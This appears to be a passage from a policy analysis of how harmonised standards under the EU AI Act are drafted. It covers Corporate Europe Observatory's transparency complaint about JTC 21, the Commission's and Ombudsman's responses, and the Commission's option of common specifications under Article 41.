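### The complaint against the Commission

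The sharpest criticism of who writes the standards comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei of creating "permissive, light-weight standards" while independent experts are outnumbered and short of money. The report draws on interviews with more than ten people active in standard-setting, and on public documents and social media.

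The absence of accuracy thresholds from the drafts is, by itself, weak evidence of industry influence. Such influence would lead one to expect drafts that leave many choices to providers, as these do, but the JRC, which has no products to sell, also doubted that a committee could set thresholds for every system. Minutes showing who had argued against thresholds would be much stronger evidence, but they are confidential.

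In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, and that people should be able to see how that law is made.

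Before the complaint, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle for standards organisations. It also said the Commission was not responsible for what those organisations produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this position difficult to reconcile with the Court's case law. In its longer reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check each final draft, but maintained that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows EU law and matches the Act's requirements.

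This distinction leaves the status of a minimum level unclear. The Commission cannot write one into a draft if the level is technical content, but it can refuse to cite a standard that lacks one if the standard needs it to match Article 15.

The Commission defended secrecy by arguing that drafts have no legal effect before citation, so the public's right to see the law does not cover them or the minutes. It also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because those rules bar members with conflicts of interest and would exclude companies that sell AI, along with their expertise. That is a reasonable objection to a ban on conflicts, but not to a rule that only required disclosure of each expert's employer.

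The two sides also disagree about who takes part. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. If 74 of those, just over half, came from these groups and all the non-respondents worked in industry, the groups' share of the 195 would be 38%. The survey also counts consultants as independent if they call themselves that, although their clients may be AI companies.

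A head count is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and ETUC told a training event run by CEN and CENELEC (2026) that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 countries. ETUC can give a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right has "limited teeth". The Commission gives ETUC about €366,000 a year on average for all its work on standards, including AI.

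After the Commission's reply, European Ombudsman Anjinho considered the question of minutes unresolved. Her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court has ruled on finished standards but not on documents from the drafting process. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

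The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. She found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so.

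The decision concerns how the Commission supervised the process and does not settle whether a committee should set error levels or whether the standards protect people well enough. Greater openness would help with those questions, because published minutes could show whether a missing error level was due to a technical obstacle, a disagreement or a lack of time.

### Common specifications

A public body can already set levels if the standards do not. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed that the Commission use common specifications for safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards fail to address. It has also proposed a benchmarking institute to address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. Article 15(2) of the Act provides some basis for this, because it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for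 accuracy and robustness.

Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows common specifications only if the standards are late, fail to comply with the request or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights, or if the standards bodies refused the request. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none likely within a reasonable period. The standards for accuracy and robustness are more than a year past the deadline, and none has been cited. The remaining doubt is whether projects that began in August 2026 will lead to a citation within a reasonable period.

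The Commission would have to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and representatives of the member states would vote on the text. For the benefits office, this means that people who answer to governments would vote on the balance between undetected fraud and wrongful investigations. Common specifications also bind more firmly than standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

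Common specifications have weaknesses too. The Commission would need the same scarce experts to write them, and its officials are no better able than JTC 21 to measure a property for which no method exists. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21, said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and promised to reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance could appear sooner, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

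Under Article 41, the Commission must repeal a common specification, or the relevant part of it, if it later cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements. Suppose the Commission adopted a minimum detection rate for emergency-call programs in 2027, and a year later JTC 21 delivered an accuracy standard that let each provider choose its own. If the Commission cited that standard without restriction, it would have to repeal the minimum.
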